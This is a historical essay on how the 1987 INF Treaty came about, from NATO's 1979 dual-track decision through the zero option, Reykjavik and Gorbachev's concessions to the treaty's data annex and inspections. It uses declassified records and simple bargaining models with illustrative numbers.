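The Carter administration did not at first see a need for new missiles. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) contains declassified records of the arguments that followed. In October 1978 British diplomats told their American counterparts that the West Germans had "overreacted" to the SS-20. The British still supported new missiles because they feared that the allies would otherwise lose confidence in Washington. They were much less enthusiastic about arms control, because they thought that NATO would bargain from weakness without long-range missiles of its own in Europe, and that governments would use the talks as an excuse not to install them.

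A few days later, West Germany said it would not accept additional ground-based missiles unless other NATO countries took some too, because it did not want to be the only target for Soviet retaliation or pressure. This condition spread the risk, but it also meant that several governments had to stay committed.

### The decision of December 1979

NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and adopted what became known as the dual-track decision. The United States would station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 GLCMs in Western Europe, starting in 1983, and in the meantime it would offer to negotiate. All the Pershings would go to West Germany, and the cruise missiles to Britain (160), Italy (112), West Germany (96), Belgium (48) and the Netherlands (48).

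NATO (1979) also set terms for the talks in its communiqué. The two superpowers would negotiate alone, starting with land-based missiles. Any limits had to be "adequately verifiable" and give both sides equal ceilings and equal rights. To show that it was not relying more heavily on nuclear weapons, NATO announced that the United States would withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe. This was a small concession, because the Pentagon had wanted to be rid of them for years.

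The planners rejected a token force, which Moscow could ignore, and chose 572 missiles, far below the 3,900 warheads that the Soviet intermediate-range force was expected to have by the mid-1980s. The historian Raymond Garthoff, whom Burr quotes, explains that an equal force might have suggested that NATO could fight a nuclear war in Europe without American strategic weapons, a prospect the West Germans feared. The planners also expected 572 missiles to give Moscow "the necessary incentive" for serious talks. Burr judges that this expectation was wrong, which is fair for the first four years.

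The prospect of the missiles had already prompted one offer. In October 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed to reduce the medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO installed nothing new. NATO turned him down, partly because his proposal left the Soviet Union free to keep deploying SS-20s.

The ministers were vague about whether the missiles were meant to be bargained away. They called deployment necessary for deterrence and also a foundation for "serious negotiations". They promised to reconsider NATO's needs once the talks had produced results, but not to cancel the programme. The Dutch ambassador had suggested in November that a very successful negotiation might allow NATO to deploy nothing, but he called this a "theoretical option". Ford's argument that NATO did not install the missiles in order to trade them fits the British position in 1979 better than the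 Dutch one.

Some allies were already wavering. Denmark had proposed a six-month delay but found no support. Belgium agreed to take its missiles only if six months of talks brought no progress, and the Netherlands put off its decision for two years. American officials had warned that some governments would make deployment "hostage to the outcome" of the negotiations.

### The zero option

Moscow at first refused even preliminary talks unless NATO revoked its decision. It dropped this condition by July 1980, and the two sides met in Geneva that autumn, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Formal negotiations began on 30 November 1981.

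Twelve days earlier, Reagan had announced the American position in a speech in Washington. Under his proposal, known as the zero option, the United States would cancel the Pershing IIs and GLCMs if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Reagan compared it to the first footstep on the moon. NATO had asked in 1979 for equal ceilings, and he proposed setting them at zero.

Many people suspected that Washington had designed the offer to fail. Moscow would have had to scrap hundreds of working missiles while Washington gave up missiles that did not yet exist, and most analysts thought Moscow would never agree. Bohlen and colleagues report that some of the proposal's supporters in Washington backed it "precisely for that reason". Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and other Pentagon hardliners favoured it, while some of the administration's more dovish members did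 not.

But the suspicion does not fit everyone involved. West German officials had pressed for a zero option themselves, and Social Democrats in West Germany and the Netherlands had been considering similar ideas since 1979. Other supporters argued that Moscow would not bargain seriously until the missiles arrived, so NATO might as well open with the position that sounded best to the public. Reagan seems to have meant it. Gassert and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Beth Fischer, write that he abhorred nuclear weapons throughout his presidency and did not believe in deterrence by mutual destruction. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, welcomed the offer in public but had deep misgivings in private, which suggests she was not certain it would fail.

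Although the offer was made in bad faith, Reagan had told the world that he would accept zero, so the United States could not later refuse without embarrassment. The hardliners therefore took a small risk that a Soviet leader might one day say yes.

### What each side would have had to concede

The Soviet delegation immediately rejected the zero option. It proposed instead that each side reduce its medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, or intended for use there, to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990. British and French weapons would count toward the Western total, which would have left no room for the new American missiles and forced the United States to withdraw aircraft as well.

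The British and French forces were the hardest problem. Soviet negotiators argued that a warhead from a French submarine would do the same damage as an American one, and that NATO could call on these weapons. The Americans replied that Britain and France controlled their own forces and were not parties to the talks. Soviet leaders had told Schmidt in July 1980 that they did not mean to include these forces, but they soon changed their minds. To settle the issue, one side would have had to give way. Moscow could accept equality with the United States alone, which would leave it with fewer missiles than its Western opponents combined, or Washington could let the Soviet ceiling rise to account for the British and French forces, against the wishes of both allies.

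Aircraft raised a similar difficulty because Moscow wanted to count American planes in Europe that could carry nuclear bombs. Most of these planes also had conventional missions, and a limit might have kept American aircraft carriers out of the Mediterranean, so the United States would have been giving up conventional strength to remove a nuclear missile. American negotiators suggested handing the question to a separate group of data experts. The group met weekly for more than a year and reached only preliminary conclusions, but it kept aircraft off the main agenda.

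The two sides also disagreed about Asia. Moscow wanted to limit only missiles in Europe, while Washington wanted a worldwide limit because crews could move SS-20s from Siberia back towards Europe and because Japan objected to a deal that left it under threat. A worldwide limit meant the Soviet Union would also have to give up the missiles it aimed at China.

Inspection caused less open conflict in these years, mainly because the two sides had no agreement to verify. The American draft treaty of February 1982 called for strict verification without saying how it would work. Real inspection would have required Moscow to give up its long-standing military secrecy, and some officials in Washington had doubts about letting Soviet inspectors near American missiles.

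### The walk in the woods

The chief negotiators came closer to a compromise than their governments did. Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation, worried that NATO would lose public support if the talks stayed stalled. In mid-1982 he met his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately and without authority from Washington, and proposed a package that became known as the "walk in the woods".

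Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The American ones would carry GLCMs, four to a launcher, and the Soviet ones would be SS-20s, with three warheads to a missile:

75 × 4 = 300 American warheads

75 × 3 = 225 Soviet warheads.

The United States would deploy no Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union could keep up to 90 SS-20s in Asia. The package also limited each side to 150 medium-range nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe but left out the British and French forces.

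Both sides would have given up a lot. Washington would have lost all 108 Pershing IIs and 164 of the planned GLCMs, or 272 of 572 missiles. It would have had more warheads in Europe than the Soviet Union, but only on slow missiles, while Soviet ballistic missiles could arrive in minutes. Based on the 243 SS-20s that the treaty's data annex later listed in the western Soviet Union, Moscow would have lost 168 there and another 72 of the 162 in Asia. In return, it would no longer have faced the Pershing II, the missile that worried it most.

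In Washington, the Office of the Secretary of Defense objected to any deal that blocked American ballistic missiles in Europe while the Soviet Union kept its own. Reagan issued a directive on the "Private INF Exchange" on 15 September 1982, according to the Wilson Center's document collection *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009). Soviet leaders did not support the proposal either. They did not want a treaty that made American missiles in Europe legitimate, and Nitze's would have allowed 300 of them. They also thought they might not have to make any concessions.

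### The protests

The anti-nuclear movements in Western Europe and the United States peaked in the early 1980s. Many people feared that the new missiles would make their countries the first targets in a war between the superpowers. In West Germany, the Krefeld Appeal, a petition against the missiles, had gathered five million signatures by 1983. Huge crowds marched in the countries due to receive the missiles. The dispute divided Schmidt's Social Democrats and helped bring down his government in 1982.

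The Soviet Union did what it could to exploit the protests, and its public statements in these years were plainly aimed at Western voters. The strategy made sense as long as the protests might succeed. Let p be the chance, as Soviet leaders saw it, that public opposition would stop the American missiles without any Soviet concession. Moscow then gained less by paying for a ban, because it might get the same result free. If H is what the removal of the American missiles was worth to it, and V is the worth of its own missiles, it should have accepted the zero option only if

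(1 − p) × H > V.

With the earlier invented values, H = 5 and V = 3, a ban stops being attractive once p is above 0.4. Soviet leaders would therefore have done better to wait even if the protesters had only an even chance of winning.

Brezhnev did not believe that NATO would deploy its missiles, and a history in Air & Space Forces Magazine lists this among his mistakes. Helmut Kohl, the Christian Democrat who had replaced Schmidt, won the West German election of March 1983, and Thatcher won the British one in June. François Mitterrand, the Socialist president of France, argued for deployment in the West German parliament, though France would host none of the missiles.

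The protests did not stop the deployment or break up the alliance. Bohlen and colleagues write that the agitation "had little effect on the course of the negotiation", but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. Pressure from the peace movement was part of the reason for Nitze's proposal, and the prospect that the movement would succeed was the main reason the Soviets delayed. The pressure also helped persuade Reagan's advisers that they needed a position with public appeal, so it played some part in the zero option that both governments eventually accepted. The Netherlands had still not received any of the missiles when the treaty was signed.

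### The missiles arrive

Under pressure from its allies, the United States offered an alternative to zero early in 1983, and both sides made further proposals that autumn.

| Proposal | American missiles | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Zero option, November 1981 | none | none |
| Soviet ceiling, 1982 | no room for new missiles, after counting British and French forces | up to 300 missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1990 |
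| Walk in the woods, mid-1982 | 300 warheads in Europe, all on GLCMs | 225 warheads in Europe, up to 270 in Asia |
| American interim offer, early 1983 | up to 450 warheads worldwide | up to 450 warheads worldwide |
| American offer, autumn 1983 | up to 420 warheads worldwide | up to 420 warheads worldwide |
| Soviet "equal reductions", autumn 1983 | none | 572 warheads fewer than before |

In its last offer, Moscow proposed to destroy 572 existing warheads if the United States did not deploy the 572 it had planned. This would have left Moscow with hundreds of warheads on INF missiles and the United States with none, but it was much more than Moscow had offered in 1979.

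The Soviet delegation stayed in the talks when the first GLCMs reached Britain in November 1983. It walked out on 23 November, when the first Pershing IIs began to arrive in West Germany, the day after the West German parliament voted to accept them. Moscow also broke off the parallel talks on strategic weapons. It had warned that it would leave if deployment began, although it had kept adding SS-20s throughout the negotiations.

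### 1984

There were no INF negotiations in 1984. The Americans installed missiles in West Germany, Italy and Britain and prepared a base in Belgium. The Soviet Union had promised "analogous measures" and moved shorter-range missiles forward into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The peace movements lost momentum once the missiles were in place.

By this point most of the conditions for a bargaining explanation were in place. The United States had missiles that Moscow badly wanted removed, Reagan's offer to remove them was three years old, and the protests had failed, so p had fallen close to zero. On the numbers above, Moscow should have accepted the zero option, but it had left the talks.

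A defender of the bargaining explanation can reply that pressure takes time to work. The Americans did not finish installing the Pershing IIs until the end of 1985, and Belgium and the Netherlands might still have refused their share. A government that has just walked out cannot easily return the next month. The Soviet leadership was also too weak to change course easily. Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, died in February 1984, and Konstantin Chernenko, who followed him, was ill for most of his thirteen months in office. By the end of 1984 Moscow was quietly signalling that it would talk again, and in January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to resume negotiations. Gorbachev had not yet taken power, so the missiles were a large part of the reason the Soviet Union returned.

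The American missiles had also made relations worse. Burr counts the 1979 decision among the causes of the collapse of détente, and reports that some officials in Moscow felt it left them nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan that same month. If hostility made concessions harder, then the deployment gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to make a deal but also made them less willing to concede anything for one. Bargaining strength can explain why Moscow had a reason to make concessions for the removal of the American missiles after 1983, and so little reason before, but not why it conceded so much. When the negotiators met again in March 1985, the Soviet side still insisted that no American missiles could stay in Europe and wanted compensation for the British and French ones.

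## What changed between 1985 and 1987

Gorbachev became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party on 11 March 1985, the day before the missile talks resumed in Geneva. Over the next two and a half years he gave up nearly every position that had blocked an agreement. He stopped asking for compensation for the British and French missiles, dropped his condition that the United States first limit its work on missile defence, and agreed to scrap the missiles in Asia and the shorter-range missiles. The American position changed much less, and the 1987 treaty did what Reagan had proposed in 1981 and more, so most of what needs explaining is the change in the Soviet position.

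### The generals' plan

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They settled almost nothing about weapons, but they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and got on better than either had expected. Gorbachev came away convinced that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, secretly had experts start work in spring 1985 on a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until after the Geneva summit. Gorbachev published the plan on 15 January 1986. In the first stage, the two superpowers would halve their strategic arsenals and eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze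 their own forces, and the nuclear powers would scrap their battlefield weapons. All remaining nuclear weapons would be eliminated by the end of the century.

The Soviet drafters of the proposal did not expect Washington to agree. Like the Pentagon hardliners who had backed the zero option in 1981, they thought the offer would make their side look good without requiring it to give anything up. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, later wrote that if the Americans accepted, Akhromeyev meant to make full use of the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. American intelligence analysts also judged, in a paper in the State Department collection, that Soviet military planners saw practically no chance of abolishing whole classes of weapons.

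Akhromeyev's reasoning is relevant to how much the SS-20 was worth to Moscow. Soviet war plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day across Western Europe. Studies by the General Staff's own research institute in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield would advance less than 50 kilometres a day, and that most of them would die of radiation. A Soviet commander who believed this had good reason to keep a European war conventional, and so to want nuclear missiles out of Europe on both sides. V, the worth of the country's own missiles, may have been falling inside the General Staff for years before relations with Washington improved. But the General Staff's archives remain closed, so the evidence comes from Warsaw Pact files and the recollections of retired officers. One official in the party's defence-industry department told American interviewers that a handful of men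 had approved the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from the factories and design bureaus. If he was right, the decision to deploy the missile is poor evidence that the army needed it.

Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the military that proposed it. His spokesman and biographer Andrei Grachev says that by adopting the military's own proposal, he trapped the generals into supporting deep cuts. Reagan also took it seriously, and refused when some of his advisers wanted to call it a publicity stunt. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told his arms control officials that the president thought abolishing nuclear weapons was "a hell of a good idea". But the Pentagon opposed the plan, as did almost all the allied leaders apart from Kohl, and Reagan's formal reply in February dealt only with the INF missiles. These were the only weapons on which Gorbachev's plan overlapped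 with an existing American offer.

Moscow also changed its mind about inspection in 1986. That September, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed to give notice of large military exercises in Europe and to admit foreign inspectors. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. Soviet governments had long treated such visits as legalized spying, and Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce the new policy. The agreement did not cover missiles, but it made it hard for Moscow to claim that inspection on Soviet soil was impossible in principle.

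### Reykjavik

By the autumn of 1986 Gorbachev was impatient. On 4 October he told his advisers that without compromises the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race and "we will lose this race". He had already proposed a quick meeting with Reagan. The Americans treated it as a rehearsal for a later summit in Washington, but Gorbachev wanted more from it. According to the Hoover Institution, he and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev overrode important institutional interests in preparing the Soviet position, although a resolution of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Communist Party and so the country, probably limited how far he could go.

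Reagan and Gorbachev met on 11 and 12 October 1986 in a guesthouse outside Reykjavik, Iceland. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and to remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe, without counting British and French forces. Reagan insisted on cuts in Asia as well, and by the second day they had a formula that allowed no such missiles in Europe and 100 warheads for each side elsewhere. Since an SS-20 carried three warheads, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 of the missiles in Asia, where it later declared 162. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan said the two sides had agreed on the basic structure of the deal at this meeting.

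The bargain collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme Reagan had announced in 1983 to build defences, partly in space, that would destroy missiles in flight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted such defences, and Gorbachev wanted both sides to observe it for at least ten more years and to confine research on space weapons to laboratories. He feared that a country with working defences could strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. Reagan saw SDI as insurance for a world without nuclear weapons and offered to share it. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. He insisted that his proposals be accepted together, so Reagan's refusal to accept the word "laboratories" also blocked the deal on missiles in Europe.

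*Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records Gorbachev telling his colleagues two days later that Reagan had shown "extreme primitivism, a caveman outlook, and intellectual impotence", and calling the Americans people without conscience. He may have exaggerated for an audience of party veterans, since on the flight home he had told his team that he was more of an optimist than before. But he also told the Politburo that there must be "only the package". Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, admitted that he had first considered a separate deal on the medium-range missiles, because they were a particular danger to the Soviet Union, but had decided against it because "Europe would slip away" from Soviet influence. Geidar Aliev added that the package had tied the Americans' hands.

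Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviet Union had taken "a major step backward" by linking everything to SDI. The two governments were closer than they knew. Hunt and Reynolds report in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988* that on 30 October the Politburo agreed to accept tests of missile defences anywhere except in space. It planned to reveal this only after Washington explained what it meant by a laboratory. Weinberger blocked any discussion of limits, so the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, never made the offer.

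### Settling the missiles separately

The Politburo gave up the package four months after insisting on it. In early February 1987 a delegation of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Akhromeyev that there would be no progress while the issues stayed linked. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile the previous December, said much the same at a public forum there. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, argued for dropping the package in a long memorandum, writing that it "only ties our hands".

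Yakovlev's reasons were mainly about American politics and had little to do with missiles, according to the National Security Archive's (2019) summary of the memorandum. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and an election was coming. If Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons before Reagan left office, he had to get negotiations moving with something smaller. Yakovlev also worried about opinion in Western Europe, because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests after a long pause. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Ligachev and the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, now spoke in favour. Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February, and a negotiating history released by the CIA dates an American draft treaty to 4 March.

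The choice can be put in the terms used earlier. Let G be Moscow's net gain from an INF treaty alone, which is H, its gain from removing the American missiles, minus V. Let S be what the rest of the package would add, and q the chance that the Americans would ever accept the whole. Holding out was worth q × (G + S), while a separate treaty, which Washington had been asking for, was worth about G. Moscow should have separated the missiles if

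G > q × (G + S).

With the invented values used earlier, H = 5 and V = 3, so G = 2. Suppose q was 0.3. If limits on SDI and the other items were worth 8, holding out for the package was worth 0.3 × (2 + 8) = 3, which was better than the 2 from a separate treaty. If they were worth only 2, holding out was worth 0.3 × (2 + 2) = 1.2, and a separate treaty was better.

The value to Moscow of limiting SDI (S) and the chance that Washington would accept the whole package (q) both seem to have fallen that winter. Soviet scientists, including Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, had persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, and Savranskaya and Blanton think his fear of it had largely faded by early 1987. The American retreat after Reykjavik made acceptance of the package less likely. Yakovlev's argument gives another reason to separate the agreements, since he expected a first treaty to improve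 the chances of the second.

### The SS-23, Asia and the German missiles

The two sides still had to settle the shorter-range missiles, and the United States had none deployed. Shultz went to Moscow in April 1987 to ask for limits, and Gorbachev offered to abolish them all. Shultz's instructions did not allow him to accept, so he had to argue for an American right to build missiles up to the Soviet number. Gorbachev, baffled, replied that he wanted to eliminate them. He also offered more intrusive inspection than Washington was ready to accept on its own territory.

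Shultz wanted the list to include the SS-23, which the Soviet army called the Oka. It was mobile, modern and newly deployed, and the Soviet Union had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the lower limit of the ban. Shultz told Gorbachev that if the Soviet Union kept it, the United States would have to put similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed to include it. He and Shevardnadze had left Marshal Akhromeyev out of the meeting until the talk moved on to strategic weapons. Soviet newspapers then reported Akhromeyev's presence in a way that implied he had approved. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", and the concession does not appear in the record.

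Many officers were furious at the concession, which Sokolov called a "state crime". Savranskaya and Blanton report that the party leadership needed about six months, and threats of disciplinary action, to bring the military into line, and that the officers stopped fighting only a week before the Washington summit. Some never signed the internal decision. This resistance, which came before the treaty was signed, is the best evidence that part of the Soviet state valued something it was giving up.

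The files also show that the American demand was less arbitrary than the generals claimed. On 16 October 1987 the senior committee on arms control discussed a paper that put the real range of the Oka (SS-23), in a modified version, at up to 600 kilometres. The drafters advised against telling the Americans. They proposed instead to extend the ban down to 400 kilometres, which would also have covered the planned American successor to the short-range Lance missile. The concession also helped the Soviet Union, because the Pentagon was thinking of converting Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version, the Pershing IB, and giving them to West Germany. Gorbachev told the Politburo in July that including the SS-23 would strike a blow at those missiles.

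By then Gorbachev had a new defence minister. On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a small Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire the previous minister, Sokolov, and some 150 other senior officers. *Gorbachev and the Military*, a CIA study from October 1987, describes the new minister, Dmitry Yazov, as "politically beholden" to Gorbachev.

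Thatcher was the most reluctant of the NATO leaders who accepted the wider ban in June. In *Mrs. Thatcher and NATO Deterrence*, a White House briefing paper, Linton Brooks (1987) advised Reagan to reassure her that he was not drifting towards an alliance without nuclear weapons. The European governments could hardly object to the first half of the ban because, as Time observed that year, they had committed themselves to the zero option in 1981, when nobody thought Moscow would accept it.

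In July Gorbachev gave up the remaining missiles in Asia. NZPA-Reuter's *Gorbachev moves to revitalise stalling talks* called it a surprise offer, made while American officials were complaining that Moscow had lost interest. It was a smaller concession than his earlier ones, since the Reykjavik formula had already reduced the Asian force to 100 warheads. Japan and China had also pressed for it. In a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Reagan's adviser Rowny recalls that both governments avoided mentioning their own fear of the SS-20 and argued instead that zero was easier to verify than a small number, and that mobile missiles could always move back towards Europe. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the offer would make a strong impression in China and Japan.

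That left West Germany's Pershing IAs. The United States owned their warheads but refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons, and Moscow refused to sign while the missiles remained. After what Reagan later described as a private plea, Kohl announced on 26 August 1987 that he would scrap them once the American and Soviet missiles were gone. He also turned down the Pentagon's converted Pershings. In September Reagan overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some INF missiles with conventional warheads. That month Shultz and Shevardnadze announced an agreement in principle.

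In October Gorbachev made a last attempt to get more in return for the INF treaty. He refused to give Shultz a date for the summit because he wanted the outline of a strategic arms treaty first, and complained that the Americans were trying to squeeze as much as possible out of him. Five days later he wrote to Reagan proposing to meet in early December.

### Why Moscow gave way

Supporters of Reagan's policy credit Western pressure. They say NATO deployed its missiles, stayed united, and waited for Moscow to make concessions to get them removed. Soviet records support part of this. Gorbachev's preparations for Reykjavik gave priority to removing the missiles from Europe, and Ligachev had thought of a separate deal because of the danger they posed. But Andropov and Chernenko had faced just as much pressure, and they responded by walking out of the talks and moving more missiles forward. Anatoly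 Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what Reagan intended. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, in a 1991 article on the lessons of the INF talks, also rejected the claim that strength alone produced the treaty, and gave more weight to Gorbachev's ideas and West European politics.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the strongest case for economic causes in their work on the end of the Cold War. They argue that the Soviet Union was falling behind and that its isolation from international production worsened the decline, so almost any leadership would have had to retrench. This fits what Gorbachev told the Politburo after Reykjavik, that a deal would have helped economic development, "and this is the main thing". Hunt and Reynolds put military spending at 20 or 30 per cent of Soviet output and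 report that even a limited answer to SDI would have cost $30 to 40 billion. Yet in the same Politburo session Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union should not touch its defence budget. The INF missiles were also already built, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. Economic strain explains why he wanted to end the arms race, and so why he needed the strategic treaty he hoped would follow, better than it explains why he scrapped more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

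In November 1987 Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, made a forecast that proved wrong because he misjudged what Gorbachev wanted. He predicted that Gorbachev was seeking a "breathing space" in which to rebuild Soviet power, and would accept only cuts that protected existing Soviet advantages. That was a reasonable inference from Soviet economic weakness, since a weak state can cut back and still bargain hard over every missile, as the Soviet Union had done before.

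Other scholars therefore look to ideas. "New thinking" was Gorbachev's name for a foreign policy that no longer treated every Western gain as a Soviet loss. It included the doctrine of "reasonable sufficiency", which meant keeping enough weapons to deter an attack without matching the enemy one for one. Some of these ideas predate the American missiles. According to Grachev, Chernyaev had sketched a programme in 1982 that included leaving Afghanistan and removing the SS-20s from Europe. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how Soviet scientists and their Western colleagues carried such ideas into government, as Velikhov and Sagdeev did over SDI. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein describes Gorbachev as learning by trying things out. In March 1987, for instance, Thatcher explained to him that Soviet forces frightened West Europeans who remembered the invasions of Hungary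 and Czechoslovakia, and he later repeated the point to the Politburo.

Ideas could change policy only if someone with power acted on them. Gorbachev replaced the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with Shevardnadze within four months of taking office. He also promoted Yakovlev and Chernyaev. These changes fit Jane Vaynman's theory of arms agreements, which gives domestic change a central place. The role of ideas is harder to separate from that of economic need, since Gorbachev may have found the new thinking persuasive partly because the old policy had become so expensive.

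The dates of Chernobyl and the Rust flight make their effects easier to judge. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and released over four hundred times as much radioactive material as the Hiroshima bomb. Gorbachev told the Politburo that "just a puff" had shown what a nuclear war would be like. The disaster seems to have increased his sense of urgency, and the attempt to hide it embarrassed a government that claimed to favour openness. But he had published his plan to remove the missiles from Europe three months before the explosion. Rust landed six weeks after Gorbachev had given up the SS-23, so his flight cannot explain that concession, though it helped Gorbachev uphold it.

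Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons, which is central to Fischer's account, went back at least to 1979, when a general at the North American air defence headquarters told him that a single Soviet missile could destroy the place and that nobody could stop it. His attitude did not change, so it cannot explain why Moscow changed its answer. It does help to explain why Washington accepted a deal over the objections of Weinberger, Nixon and Kissinger, and why Gorbachev thought a radical offer was worth making. But Reagan saw SDI as the way to abolish nuclear weapons, and that belief wrecked the larger bargain at Reykjavik. By 1987 he also wanted a deal because he needed a success after the Iran scandal.

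Protests had failed to stop the missile deployments in 1983, but they had helped commit Western governments to the zero option. Soviet leaders still wanted to win over West European opinion, and both Yakovlev and Shevardnadze cited it as an argument for separating the missiles from the wider arms control package. US government polls in the autumn of 1987 showed that West Europeans thought far better of Gorbachev than of Reagan.

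On this evidence, the American missiles were probably necessary for a treaty of this kind, but they do not explain its terms. Another Soviet leader under the same pressure could have insisted on cuts to British and French nuclear forces, kept the Soviet missiles in Asia and refused to give up the SS-23, as his generals wished. Gorbachev agreed to destroy more missiles than the Americans did because he wanted a different relationship with the United States and thought this was the quickest way to start one.

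### Dating the thaw

Setting the weapons talks beside the rest of Soviet-American relations gives a rough date for the thaw.

| Date | Weapons talks | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Geneva summit, no agreement on missiles | leaders begin to meet; war continues in Afghanistan |
| October 1986 | zero in Europe agreed, then lost over SDI | disputes over human rights and regional wars |
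| December 1986 | missiles still tied to SDI | Gorbachev releases Sakharov |
| February to August 1987 | all the main INF bargains | spy scandal; Reagan's speech at the Berlin Wall |
| September 1987 | agreement in principle | private Soviet promise to leave Afghanistan |
| December 1987 | treaty signed | Soviet troops still in Afghanistan |
| February to May 1988 | US Senate debates and approves the treaty | public promise to leave Afghanistan; Reagan withdraws "evil empire" |
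| December 1988 | no strategic treaty yet | Gorbachev announces cuts in conventional forces |

Relations between the two countries were tense in the spring of 1987, when the hardest concessions came. American newspapers reported that Marine guards had let Soviet spies into the American embassy in Moscow, and the Senate urged Shultz to cancel his trip there. The case against the guards later collapsed because investigators had coerced false confessions. In May Reagan told the conservative writer William Buckley that he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire, and in June he stood at the Berlin Wall and challenged Gorbachev to tear it down.

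Relations were still hostile in many ways on the day of the signing. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, and Reagan's directive for the summit instructed American officials to keep supporting anti-communist forces abroad and to let nothing complicate SDI. The two sides had not settled what the 1972 ABM Treaty allowed. Germany and Europe were still divided, with large Soviet armies in the east. During the summit, Gorbachev offered to stop sending arms to Central America if Washington did the same, but the Americans had not expected the offer and did not pursue it.

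The larger changes came after 1987. Soviet forces left Afghanistan between May 1988 and February 1989, the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and the Soviet Union and the United States signed the strategic arms treaty in July 1991. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, knew the country as well as anyone in the administration. An editorial note to *Notes of CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 20, 1988* records that he concluded only in May 1988 that Gorbachev's reforms were fundamental. Four days later, Reagan said in Red Square that the "evil empire" had belonged to another era.

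By the definition used here, a mutual thaw dates from the first half of 1988, with some early signs from the end of 1986, and the main bargains came before it. Supporters of the thaw reading can argue, with some justification, that Moscow had changed its attitude well before then and that Gorbachev's meetings with Reagan had built enough trust for him to take risks. Matlock thought the new Soviet openness to inspection had become a symbol of growing trust that made the treaty possible. But the trust was thin: in October 1986 Gorbachev was insulting Reagan to the Politburo and hiding his concessions on SDI from him, and a year later his officials were still advising him to conceal the range of the Oka.

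The treaty then helped to produce the thaw. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 17 December 1987 that the whole development of Soviet-American relations had depended on it. The treaty gave him proof to show his critics that the Americans would sign and keep to a bargain. It also let many Americans see him for the first time, and a poll that month found that 65 per cent viewed him favourably, against 61 per cent for Reagan. But some of what followed had the same cause as the treaty and would probably have happened without it. Shevardnadze, for example, told Shultz in September 1987, before the treaty was finished, that the decision to leave Afghanistan had already been made.

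The Soviet Union therefore changed its policy first, and most of the treaty's terms followed from that change. Many senior American officials still regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy playing for time, but the United States could sign because Gorbachev had accepted an American proposal and offered to let inspectors check that he was carrying it out.

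## How the missiles were counted and destroyed

Before inspectors could check that the missiles were gone, each government had to tell the other how many it had and where it kept them. The two governments recorded this information in a memorandum that serves as the treaty's data annex. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* reproduces the memorandum, along with a protocol on how to destroy each type of missile.

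For every base and depot, the two sides gave map coordinates and the number of missiles, launchers and supporting items as of 1 November 1987. The entry for Sovetsk, an old SS-4 base near the Baltic, lists 5 missiles, 6 launch stands, 11 transporter vehicles, 7 erectors, 52 propellant tanks and 6 training missiles. They also exchanged site diagrams, photographs and measurements of each type. An SS-20, for instance, was 16.49 metres long and weighed 42.7 tonnes in its launch canister, the tube that held it until firing.

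The photographs soon helped Soviet inspectors notice a discrepancy at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, according to an escort officer interviewed in Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency. Some GLCM canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official pictures, and the inspectors worried that the United States had more versions of the missile than it had declared. The officer says they asked about the difference but did not accuse anyone of cheating.

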